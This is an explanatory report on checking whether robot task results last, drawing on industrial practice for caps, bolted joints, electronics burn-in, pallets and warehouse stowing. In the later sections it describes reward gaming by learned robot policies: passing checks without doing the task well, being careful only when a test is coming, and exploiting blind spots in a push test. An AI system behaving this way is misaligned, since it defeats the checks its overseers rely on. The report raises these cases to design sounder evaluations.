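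Staff on a busy line can't wait a day to find out that a capping machine is set wrongly. eBottles, another supplier, suggests tightening sample caps to each end of the specified range, then measuring removal torque immediately and after 24 hours. In its example, a cap tightened to 13 inch-pounds takes 10 inch-pounds to open immediately and 6 to 7 a day later. Once staff know how the two readings are related, they can set the machine using the immediate one. The earlier suggestion for training robots on overnight results also uses occasional delayed measurements to calibrate a quick one.

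The example also shows how easily a limit can be set incorrectly. Caps tightened to 17 inch-pounds, the top of the range, took 12 inch-pounds to open when tested immediately, so the immediate readings ran from 10 to 12. But eBottles gives the acceptable range as 8 to 12. A production line using that range would accept caps looser than any in the test, with no evidence of how they would perform the next day.

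Torque tests on bottle caps use small samples. A procedure from Checkline, which sells torque testers, calls for at least ten new, randomly chosen bottles and closures to determine application and removal torque, and ten more to find the stripping torque, at which the thread gives way. All of them must first spend at least 24 hours at about 23°C. If one cap in twenty is bad, a random sample of ten bottles will include no bad cap 60 percent of the time. Ten readings are much better at revealing a machine that under-tightens every cap, because they give a fair estimate of the average torque.

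ASTM International's *New ASTM Torque Retention Standard Aid Medicine Cap Tightness Tests* (2014) announced a separate standard for medicine bottles, whose caps must keep children out and keep the medicine fresh. The general torque-retention test that Mecmesin summarizes also has a "dynamic" version, in which bottles go through distribution cycles before anyone opens them. This version makes sense because many of Syal's shaken and dropped bottles leaked, while none of the untouched ones did.

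### Turning bolts a little further

German car companies tighten more than 100 million threaded fasteners every working day, according to *Inspection Process Management for Static Torques on Bolted Joints* (2024), a guide from the German car industry association VDA. The most common inspection measures the static, or residual, torque, which is the torque needed to turn a tightened bolt slightly further. PCB's *Advanced Torque Audit* gives the usual extra turn as 5 to 10 degrees. On a bolt with a 1.5 mm pitch, a 10-degree turn advances the thread by only 0.04 mm.

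*The Importance of Torque Auditing*, an article in the trade magazine *Assembly*, puts the audit from a few minutes to several hours after installation. VDA recommends always using the same interval for a given joint and finishing the audit before the joint is exposed to any vibration or heat. Joints settle and adhesives cure, so the interval is meant to keep readings comparable, not to give bad bolts time to fail. The audit is mainly useful for finding assembly errors, such as a bolt that the tool missed, and a bolt that will shake loose on the road can still pass it.

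The tightening tool's tolerance often does not work as the audit limit because too many other things affect the reading. To catch real errors without raising false alarms, companies instead base their limits on experience, default values or earlier measurements, and may revise them when conditions change. Robot researchers could set time limits in the same way. Testing the two-second limit on handovers known to be sound would probably have revealed that it rejected many slow but secure ones.

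Torque is a poor guide to preload. VDA gives the relationship for standard metric threads as

$$M = F\left(0.16\,P + 0.58\,d_2\,\mu_G + \frac{D}{2}\,\mu_K\right)$$

where $M$ is the tightening torque, $F$ the preload, $P$ the pitch, $d_2$ the mean thread diameter and $D$ the effective diameter of the contact under the head. The friction coefficients are $\mu_G$ in the thread and $\mu_K$ under the head. Only the pitch term produces preload, and it accounts for 8 to 16 percent of the torque. Friction takes the rest and varies so much that the highest preload in a batch tightened to the same torque is typically about twice the lowest.

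Residual torque is an imperfect measure of the tension that remains in a joint, particularly an old one, although Brad Mountz, president of the company Mountz, describes it to Assembly as the amount of that tension. Fast Fix Technology's *What is a residual torque measurement?* (2023) warns that friction tends to rise over time, which can hide a loss of preload. For a 10 mm bolt with a pitch of 1.5 mm, a mean thread diameter of 9 mm and a $D$ of 13 mm, VDA's formula gives the same torque at 22 percent less preload if both friction coefficients rise from 0.12 to 0.16. A late audit could therefore pass a bolt that had lost a fifth of its clamping force. For critical joints, PCB recommends a method that at least estimates the clamping force.

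VDA rules out measuring the torque needed to loosen a bolt as a routine production inspection because that torque doesn't quantify the preload. Another check is to apply the specified torque and confirm that the bolt doesn't move, but this cannot detect a bolt that is too tight.

Any of these tests may also change the joint, so nobody can measure the same bolt twice to see whether the readings agree. VDA's solution is to test the measurement method on a device that simulates a bolt. Two people each take three readings at four settings, and the method is good enough if its uncertainty is no more than 30 percent of the tolerance. In VDA's example, the tolerance is 8 N·m and the uncertainty is about 25 percent of it.

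### Burning in electronics

An electronic component can work when new and fail after a few days of use. In burn-in, manufacturers run components hot and under power so that the weak ones fail before they go on sale. *MIL-STD-883E*, an older edition of the US military's test standard for microcircuits, specifies minimum burn-in times for two classes of component. It requires longer times for class S and allows shorter times at higher temperatures.

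| Temperature (°C) | Class B (hours) | Class S (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 160 | 240 |
| 150 | 80 | 120 |
| 200 | 28 | Not listed |
| 250 | 12 | Not listed |

Much of the procedure is meant to ensure that the waiting period is valid. Staff check voltages and signals at the start and end. If the components lose power for more than ten minutes in total during the last eight hours, the test must continue for at least eight more hours without interruption. Staff must then finish measuring the components within 96 hours, or put them back on test at 125°C for at least another 24 hours. This deadline is probably there because some faults partly recover once the heat and voltage are removed, so a late check could miss them.

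A component can fail burn-in while still working, if its electrical readings have drifted too far from their earlier values. *MIL-M-38510/657A*, a specification for military microcircuits, requires removing components that have drifted too far or are outside their limits. It also limits failures in class S lots to 5 percent in static burn-in and 5 percent in dynamic burn-in. A high failure rate counts against the whole lot even after the failed components are removed, presumably because the remaining components may share the same fault. Similarly, if a tenth of the caps a robot tightened in one shift are loose the next day, replacing only those caps is probably not enough.

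A component's hazard rate is often highest at the beginning of its life, when manufacturing defects show up. Burn-in makes the defective minority fail, so the remaining components are more reliable on average. Storing capped bottles for a week does not have the same benefit, because the good caps lose torque too.

Life tests measure how long a sample of components lasts. *MIL-STD-883G*, a later edition of the test standard, sets a minimum of 1,000 hours at 125°C for a standard life test. For a test of that length, NASA (2023) gives a sample of 45 components for 90 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the lot are defective. The number is easy to derive if a single failure rejects the lot. When 5 percent are defective, the chance that 45 random components are all good is

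$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.10$$

The same arithmetic works for towers. If a robot builds 45 of them under the same conditions and all are standing an hour later, a researcher can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent fall within an hour. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 percent fall, the researcher would need 230 towers, all still standing after an hour.

Another life test in *MIL-STD-883E* measures components after 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and so on, doubling up to 512 hours. The eight readings cover three weeks, and most of them come early. This schedule suits anything that changes quickly at first and then slows down, as the caps in Greenway's study did.

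### Loads that copy later use

An electrical connector may seem fully seated when its latch has caught only partly. Pulling on it after the click is a quick test. The pull should be stronger than any the cable is likely to exert in use, but too weak to damage a good latch. If the cable will never pull with more than 20 N and a good latch breaks at 80 N, a 40 N pull won't damage a good latch, and a connector that passes could lose nearly half its strength and still hold in use.

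Proof loading applies the same idea to hooks, chains and structural joints. An inspector loads the part once beyond its working load and checks that nothing has cracked, slipped or bent. Like shaking a grasp, this tests only current strength, so the test load has to exceed the working load by enough to cover any strength the part is expected to lose to wear, corrosion or relaxation before the next inspection.

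Vibration screening doesn't have to match service conditions as closely. Quanterion's *Environmental Stress Screening* describes a process that manufacturers apply to every unit to expose hidden defects. It can range from simple burn-in to many cycles of temperature and vibration at extreme limits. Unlike the cap tests, it leaves no unit untested, but good units must still have enough life left for the customer afterward.

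Pallet tests are tied more directly to what happens in a truck. Smithers' *What is EUMOS 40509?* explains a European test of whether a load could topple under sudden braking or in a wide turn. Many European trucks have soft sides, so falling cargo could break through and land on the road. According to Lansmont's *Test method for load unit rigidity*, the test is also part of EU rules on roadside inspections of commercial vehicles. *Informative Guidance* (2025), from EUMOS, the association behind the test, gives separate advice on choosing the acceleration. It covers the minimum acceleration that a load must withstand on its own in a vehicle or container.

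POLIFILM, which makes packaging film, accelerates pallets at up to 0.8 g to simulate emergency braking or a swerve. The pallet reaches the target acceleration in under 300 milliseconds and stays there for at least as long. A separate tilt test simulates the 0.5 g sideways force in a bend. At a tilt of about 27 degrees, gravity pulls the pallet sideways half as hard as it presses it onto the platform.

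These levels are demanding for a tall load. By the tipping formula given earlier, a rigid load 1.5 m tall on a 1.2 by 0.8 m pallet starts to tip at 0.8 g lengthwise and 0.53 g sideways, so even with perfect wrapping it would have almost no margin.

According to POLIFILM, the European standard allows a pallet load to deform temporarily by up to 10 percent during a disturbance and covers permanent deformation separately. POLIFILM's own specification limits permanent deformation to 5 percent of the pallet's height, or 8 cm for a load 1.6 m tall. A test for robot-built towers could make the same distinction, allowing some sway but very little lasting shift in the blocks.

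Manufacturers use these tests to compare packaging designs and ways of bracing the load. A good result for one pallet doesn't show that a robot stacked the next one properly, so each pallet still needs its own check.

### What Amazon's stowing robots count

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that put items into "pods", fabric bookcases divided into bins. Elastic bands across the front of each bin hold the items in while mobile robots carry the pod around the warehouse. Transport then tests every successful stow under real conditions. The stowing robots have made more than 500,000 stows, and human annotators classified the outcomes of 100,000 recent attempts.

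| Outcome | Share of attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86 |
| Item not inserted and still in the gripper | 9.31 |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77 |
| Other defect | 0.82 |
| Damage | 0.24 |

The results cover what happened at the stow and do not include a count of items that fell out after the pod had left. The closest figure to such a count is the 819 defects in the "other" category, which includes items hanging out of a bin and bands that had not closed properly. These could cause problems as the pod moves. At the robots' average rate of 224 items an hour, there were about two "other" defects an hour, but the results do not show how many led to a fall. Late falls among the 85,859 successes could outnumber these defects. If 1 percent of those items fell out later, there would be about 859 late falls.

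Amazon may well keep such records without publishing them. The system avoids placements that seem likely to fail later. For example, it stacks items only in limited cases, because stacked items can slip out between the bands when the pod moves. The paper does not measure how well avoiding these placements works.

An earlier stow may have caused some of the falls that annotators did count. The category covers any item that drops to the floor, including one already in the pod. If the robot pushes against a book that an earlier attempt placed badly and the book falls, the current attempt counts as a defect and the earlier one remains a success. The reversal rule in *Good Robot!* could penalize the wrong action in the same way.

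Other items fall just after the robot lets go. The robot failed to separate the bands completely on 4.8 percent of stows, and this caused 19 percent of the falls. Sometimes a band flings the released item back out of the bin. The system continues the stow when it detects an overlapping band, because 60 percent of these attempts still succeed and trying takes only one to four more seconds. Hudson and colleagues say this has to change as the system expands. An item that stays in the gripper only delays the robot, but a person has to deal with an item on the floor.

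The planner that chooses each stow is also designed for speed. For each option, it estimates the number of items stowed per hour as

$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $N$ is the number of items stowed so far, $T$ is the time taken so far, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the times for a successful and a failed attempt. An item that falls out an hour later still adds one to $N$. Like a reward at the end of an episode, the score does not depend on how long the item will stay in place.

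A planner that scores better on this measure could therefore make late falls more or less common. In a comparison on one workcell, predictions learned from past attempts raised the average stowing rate from 307.6 to 326 items an hour. Hudson and colleagues report only this rate for the comparison. One remedy would be to define $p$ as the chance that the item is still in place when the pod next reaches a station.

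### Finding out which stows failed

Warehouse data can reveal problems that a short trial would miss, because the pods carry real goods through turns and stops, and the number of stows is large enough for rare failures to appear. A fault that affects one stow in 10,000 would occur about ten times in 100,000 attempts, though someone would still have to detect it.

The cause of a fall is hard to trace, especially because people and robots keep adding and removing items from the bins. An item that slips into the neighboring bin may go unnoticed for a long time, until a picker can't find it, and by then the problem looks like an inventory error. Items that sell quickly also have less time to fall, so a low number of falls may partly reflect fast sales.

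Amazon could randomly assign pods to be stowed by robots or people, then compare how many items had fallen or moved by the next visit. Pickers and rough journeys should affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference would point to the stowing method without the need to explain each fall.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 items stowed by people and 2 in 1,000 stowed by robots fall out before the next visit. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 23,500 items per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, if the falls are independent. One robot working 20 hours a day at the reported rate would stow that many in a little over five days. If one bad journey tends to empty several bins at once, the trial would need more pods.

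Amazon already has much of what this would require. Its cameras photograph each pod when it arrives at a robot station, and it assigned pods at random when comparing planners. Repeating that comparison and counting missing and displaced items at each pod's next visit would show whether the faster planner also causes more items to fall later.

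## The two remedies compared

No published study seems to have tested the same set of robot task outcomes both by waiting and by disturbing them, and then compared which failures each test found. Some grasping studies come close because they shake objects that the robot has already lifted successfully.

*2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (2026) compares five ways of grasping. After each successful lift, the robot swung the object back and forth, turned the gripper 90 degrees and swung it again. One baseline lifted the object in 70 percent of trials and still held it after the shaking in 55 percent, so about a fifth of the grasps that passed the first check failed the second. The best planner's success rate fell from 100 to 95 percent. The experiment did not include similar grasps held still for the same length of time, so some of these objects might have slipped even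 without the shaking.

The researchers also pressed on the surviving objects with a force gauge until they turned 20 degrees. Objects from the planner that did best in the shaking test took an average of 3.2 N to turn, while the runner-up's took 3.95 N. The same methods can therefore rank differently under different disturbances.

In *PoseIt* (2022), a robot holds each object in a set pose for one second and then shakes it, and people label both phases. In *SpectGRASP* (2021) and *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (2025), a robot lifts, rotates and shakes each object in turn. None of the three includes a long wait. *Reaching, Grasping and Re-grasping* (2020) tests a ten-second hold with and without random forces of 12 or 15 N, but these appear to be separate trials, and the robot could grasp the object again if it slipped.

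A researcher could make the missing comparison in a simulator. They would save each scene at the moment of success, leave one copy alone and disturb another, then count how many scenes failed one test, both or neither. Until someone does this, a simple model gives a rough idea of the difference.

### Ten days or 83 seconds

Suppose that some results are sound and never fail, while each weak one has the same constant hazard rate $h$. A wait of length $t$ catches this share of the weak results:

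$$1 - e^{-ht}$$

If $h$ is 0.01 per hour, a one-minute wait catches about 0.02 percent of delayed failures. Catching 90 percent takes about 230 hours, or nearly ten days.

Reliability engineers describe a harsher test by its acceleration factor $A$, the number of times faster that items fail under it. In the standard model that Escobar and Meeker (2006) describe in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, a test of length $t$ has the same effect as ordinary use for $At$, so it catches

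$$1 - e^{-Aht}$$

If a disturbance speeds up failure 10,000-fold, one minute of it makes about 81 percent of the weak results fail, and 83 seconds makes 90 percent fail. If 10 percent of results were weak to begin with, about 2 percent of those that survive the minute of disturbance are weak, compared with 10 percent of those that survive a minute of waiting.

But a factor of 10,000 needs a good justification. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer Evans, who says that factors of 10 are reasonable but much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". With a factor of 10, a minute of disturbance catches only 0.17 percent of the weak results, and it takes 23 hours to catch 90 percent.

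Large acceleration factors are easier to believe when the test repeats an ordinary event more often without making it more severe. In one example, a washing machine bearing lasts a median of 12 years at 8 loads a week. Running 112 loads a week shortens this to about 10 months, if the bearing still survives the same number of loads.

The same reasoning can apply to a tower. Suppose it gets one jolt an hour, and one jolt in 100 comes from a direction in which the tower is weak and topples it. The hazard rate is then 0.01 per hour. A machine that reproduced those jolts nearly three times a second, with the same mix of directions, would reach the 10,000-fold acceleration without making any jolt stronger than normal. This works only if the blocks don't shift slightly with each jolt, because otherwise the rapid test will wear down a tower that would have stood.

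### The test has to cause the same failure

The calculation works only if the disturbance causes the same kind of failure as ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test in which engineers ran light-emitting diodes at high temperatures and currents to predict their normal lifetime. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 mA, a new kind of failure appeared. When the engineers included those results, they calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

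A robot's test can go wrong in the same way if the robot pushes a tower so hard that the blocks slide, when in normal use the tower would only tip. A test can also miss failures. Shaking a bottle can make its cap turn or leak, but it does little to speed up the slow relaxation of the plastic.

Electronics testing shows how quickly a disturbance can expose hidden defects, and also its limits. *RADC Guide to Environmental Stress Screening* (Florentino, 1986) estimates failure rates for hidden defects in military equipment under different tests. Defects that respond to constant temperature fail at a rate of 0.0013 per hour at 25°C, so waiting 200 hours finds about 22 percent of them. Defects that respond to vibration fail at a rate of 5.9 per hour at an average (root-mean-square) acceleration of 6 g, so ten minutes of vibration finds a little over 60 percent of them.

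The second rate is about 4,500 times the first, but this is not a true acceleration factor because the two tests find partly different defects. Vibration is better at finding loose hardware and debris, and heat is better at finding contamination and components whose values drift. Florentino reports that on average about 20 percent of defects respond to vibration and 80 percent to temperature cycling, so longer vibration would still miss the defects that respond only to temperature cycling.

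The model can include this limit. Let $s$ be the share of failures that the disturbance can trigger, and $d$ the chance that the checker notices one when it happens. The share caught is then

$$s\,d\left(1 - e^{-Aht}\right)$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $d = 0.95$, the earlier 81 percent falls to 46 percent.

The constant hazard rate is also a simplification. Quanterion cites an estimate that electronic systems fail four times as often when first deployed as they do a year later. When the rate falls like this, more failures appear in the first hours of waiting than in later ones. A relaxing cap may instead be unlikely to leak on its first day and more likely to leak later, as it loses preload. The ten-day figure is therefore only a guide to the scale of the problem.

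### A stack, a cap and a joint

The table applies both remedies to the three running examples.

| Result | What waiting catches | What disturbing catches | Cost | Risk to a good result | How a policy could pass without doing the task well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling stack | Stacks already out of balance, nearly always within three seconds | Stacks that only just balance, if the push comes from the right side | Seconds for either | None from waiting; a push can shift or topple sound blocks | Leave the blocks barely balanced, or brace them only against the pushes used in training |
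| Loosening cap | Liners and plastics that relax, if someone then measures force or torque | Caps that turn or leak when shaken and dropped | A day or more of storage, or about an hour of shaking and dropping | Measuring removal torque loosens the cap; a drop can damage a sound bottle | Overtighten the cap, which raises the torque but can damage the thread or liner |
| Slipping joint | Joints under load that relax until they slip | Loose pins and half-latched connectors | Hours or days of waiting, or seconds for a pull | A pull can start a sound pin moving or strain a good latch | Jam the part in crooked, so that it resists the pull but fits badly |

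For stacks, a short wait takes so little time that there is little reason to leave it out. In *OA-WAM* (2026), a real two-armed robot has 60 seconds to stack one block on another, and the stack must stay stable for three seconds after release. Over 20 trials, those waits add up to one minute. A push or tilt is worth adding if people will walk past the stack or move it.

Disturbing works best on joints. An unloaded connector can sit half-latched on a bench indefinitely, so waiting is almost useless, while a pull reveals the fault in seconds. Caps need both waiting and disturbing, and neither test is quick.

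### Disturb, then wait

A push can cause a failure that takes time to develop. It may shift a block onto a soft edge that slowly gives way, or set liquid sloshing in a cup. The robot should therefore wait after the disturbance before the final check.

A short wait before applying the stress is also useful. The gripper test in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), which uses a standard set of household objects, has the robot lift an object, hold it for three seconds, rotate it by 90 degrees and hold it for another three seconds. If the object falls during the first hold, the rotation cannot have caused the fall. Florentino recommends testing electronics immediately before the stress for the same reason.

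The checker should also keep running during the disturbance. Florentino estimates that 50 to 80 percent of hidden defects in electronics may show up only while the equipment is under stress. A half-latched connector could similarly lose contact during a pull and regain it afterwards, so a check at the end would miss the fault.

If the result weakens slowly, the long wait should come before the stress test. A newly tightened cap may survive a drop that would make it leak a week later, so Syal stored his bottles before shaking and dropping them.

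### What sampling costs

Suppose a robot tries to build 1,000 towers and 800 pass the immediate check. Of these, 80 are weak and will fall within ten minutes because of jolts from nearby machinery. A 15-second series of pushes and tilts topples 80 percent of the weak towers, but also 2 percent of the sound ones. The robot has only one table, so it can't build during a test.

| Plan | Extra robot time (hours) | Weak towers found | Sound towers toppled |
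|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten minutes after every success | 133 | 80 | 0 |
| Wait after a random 100 successes | 17 | About 10 | 0 |
| Push every tower | 3.3 | 64 | About 14 |
| Push every tower, but wait first with a random 100 | 20 | About 66 | About 14 |

Sampling reduces the total robot time, but each weak tower found still takes 100 minutes. Pushing takes about three minutes per weak tower. Florentino suggests comparing this kind of figure with the average cost of a repair in the field. If someone can fix a fallen tower in five minutes, waiting ten minutes after every success is a poor way to prevent falls.

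A random sample is enough to estimate how often results fail. Sampling is also the only practical choice when the test destroys the result, as when someone opens a cap to measure its torque. It works well for faults with a common cause, such as a robot that under-tightens everything. When faults are independent and each result goes to a customer, every item needs some kind of test. Quanterion describes a compromise for electronics, in which engineers stress a few early units severely to find the limits that guide how much stress to apply to every unit.

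The last plan in the table also provides an estimate of how often the push topples sound towers. Any tower in the sample that stands for ten minutes is sound by definition, and can then be pushed. With about 90 such towers and a true rate of 2 percent, the estimate would be rough, but it would be enough to detect a push that was far too strong.

### Evaluation and training

An evaluation needs an accurate failure rate, and a modest sample can often provide one. If 10 of the 100 sampled towers fall, the true rate is probably between about 5 and 18 percent. Comparing policies takes more data. For each policy, a researcher would need about 435 towers, or 72 hours of waiting, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one.

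Training needs a reward for each attempt and may take many thousands of attempts. At the earlier rate of 30 seconds per attempt, waiting ten minutes after every success would make training about 17 times as long.

Sampling can still produce the right reward on average. The program gives every tower that passes the immediate check a reward of 1, then tests one in eight at random and subtracts 8 if the tower falls. A weak tower earns 1 seven times out of eight and −7 the other time:

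$$\tfrac{7}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(-7) = 0$$

The average reward is the same as it would be if the program tested every tower. The program must choose which towers to test after the robot has finished, or the policy could learn to take care only when a test is coming.

The drawback of delayed checks is that they give a noisy training signal. In the example, the policy would receive about ten large penalties in 1,000 attempts, and all its information about durability would come from those ten. Pushing every tower gives the policy 64 correct warnings and 14 false ones in a fifth of the time. For most training on real robots, it is probably better to push every tower and use delayed checks on a sample to audit the push test.

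The audit is necessary because a policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward. Wan and colleagues point out that some average error is acceptable in a verdict used only to rank policies, but a verdict used as a reward must not leave errors that a policy can learn to exploit. A push test that fails to detect a fifth of weak towers may be accurate enough for comparing two policies, but if it always misses the same kind of tower, a policy trained against it may learn to build that kind.

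They also propose measuring this problem by scoring the policy at the start and end of training, both on the training check, which supplied the reward, and on checks the policy never trained against. Dividing the gain on the other checks by the gain on the training check gives the share of the improvement that was real. For example, if survival under the push rises from 60 to 90 percent and survival over ten minutes rises from 55 to 70 percent, the ratio is 0.5. But with 100 towers in each ten-minute check, the true gain in ten-minute survival could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

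### Is a cheaper verdict less credible?

The survey by Wan and colleagues compares the availability and credibility of different ways to judge robots. A verdict is more available if it takes fewer resources, arrives earlier and can be repeated more often. It is more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task. They find that credibility tends to fall as availability rises, moving from human judges to written rules, then trained models, then signals from inside the policy.

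In delayed verification, the checks that better predict whether a result will last mostly take longer. The immediate check takes almost no time and can run at every step, but it is little help in predicting whether a result will last. Waiting ten minutes gives better evidence. In the tower example, pushing the tower falls between the two. It takes a fortieth of the time that waiting does, but it passes some towers that would later fall and fails some that would have stood. Pushing is also harder to repeat than a camera or simulator check, because each push may move the blocks.

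In some cases, however, an active test is clearly more informative than waiting. In the model, one minute of the right disturbance catches 81 percent of the weak results, while one minute of waiting catches almost none. Similarly, a light push can reveal more about a barely balanced tower than a week of watching it, and measuring a cap's preload can reveal more than a day in storage.

These exceptions don't contradict the survey, which compares different sources of judgment. Waiting and pushing can use the same success checker, so the difference in their credibility comes from the conditions under which the checker runs. Wan and colleagues note that a written rule is reliable only where its physical assumptions match the task. A longer wait helps only if something happens during it that would make the result fail.
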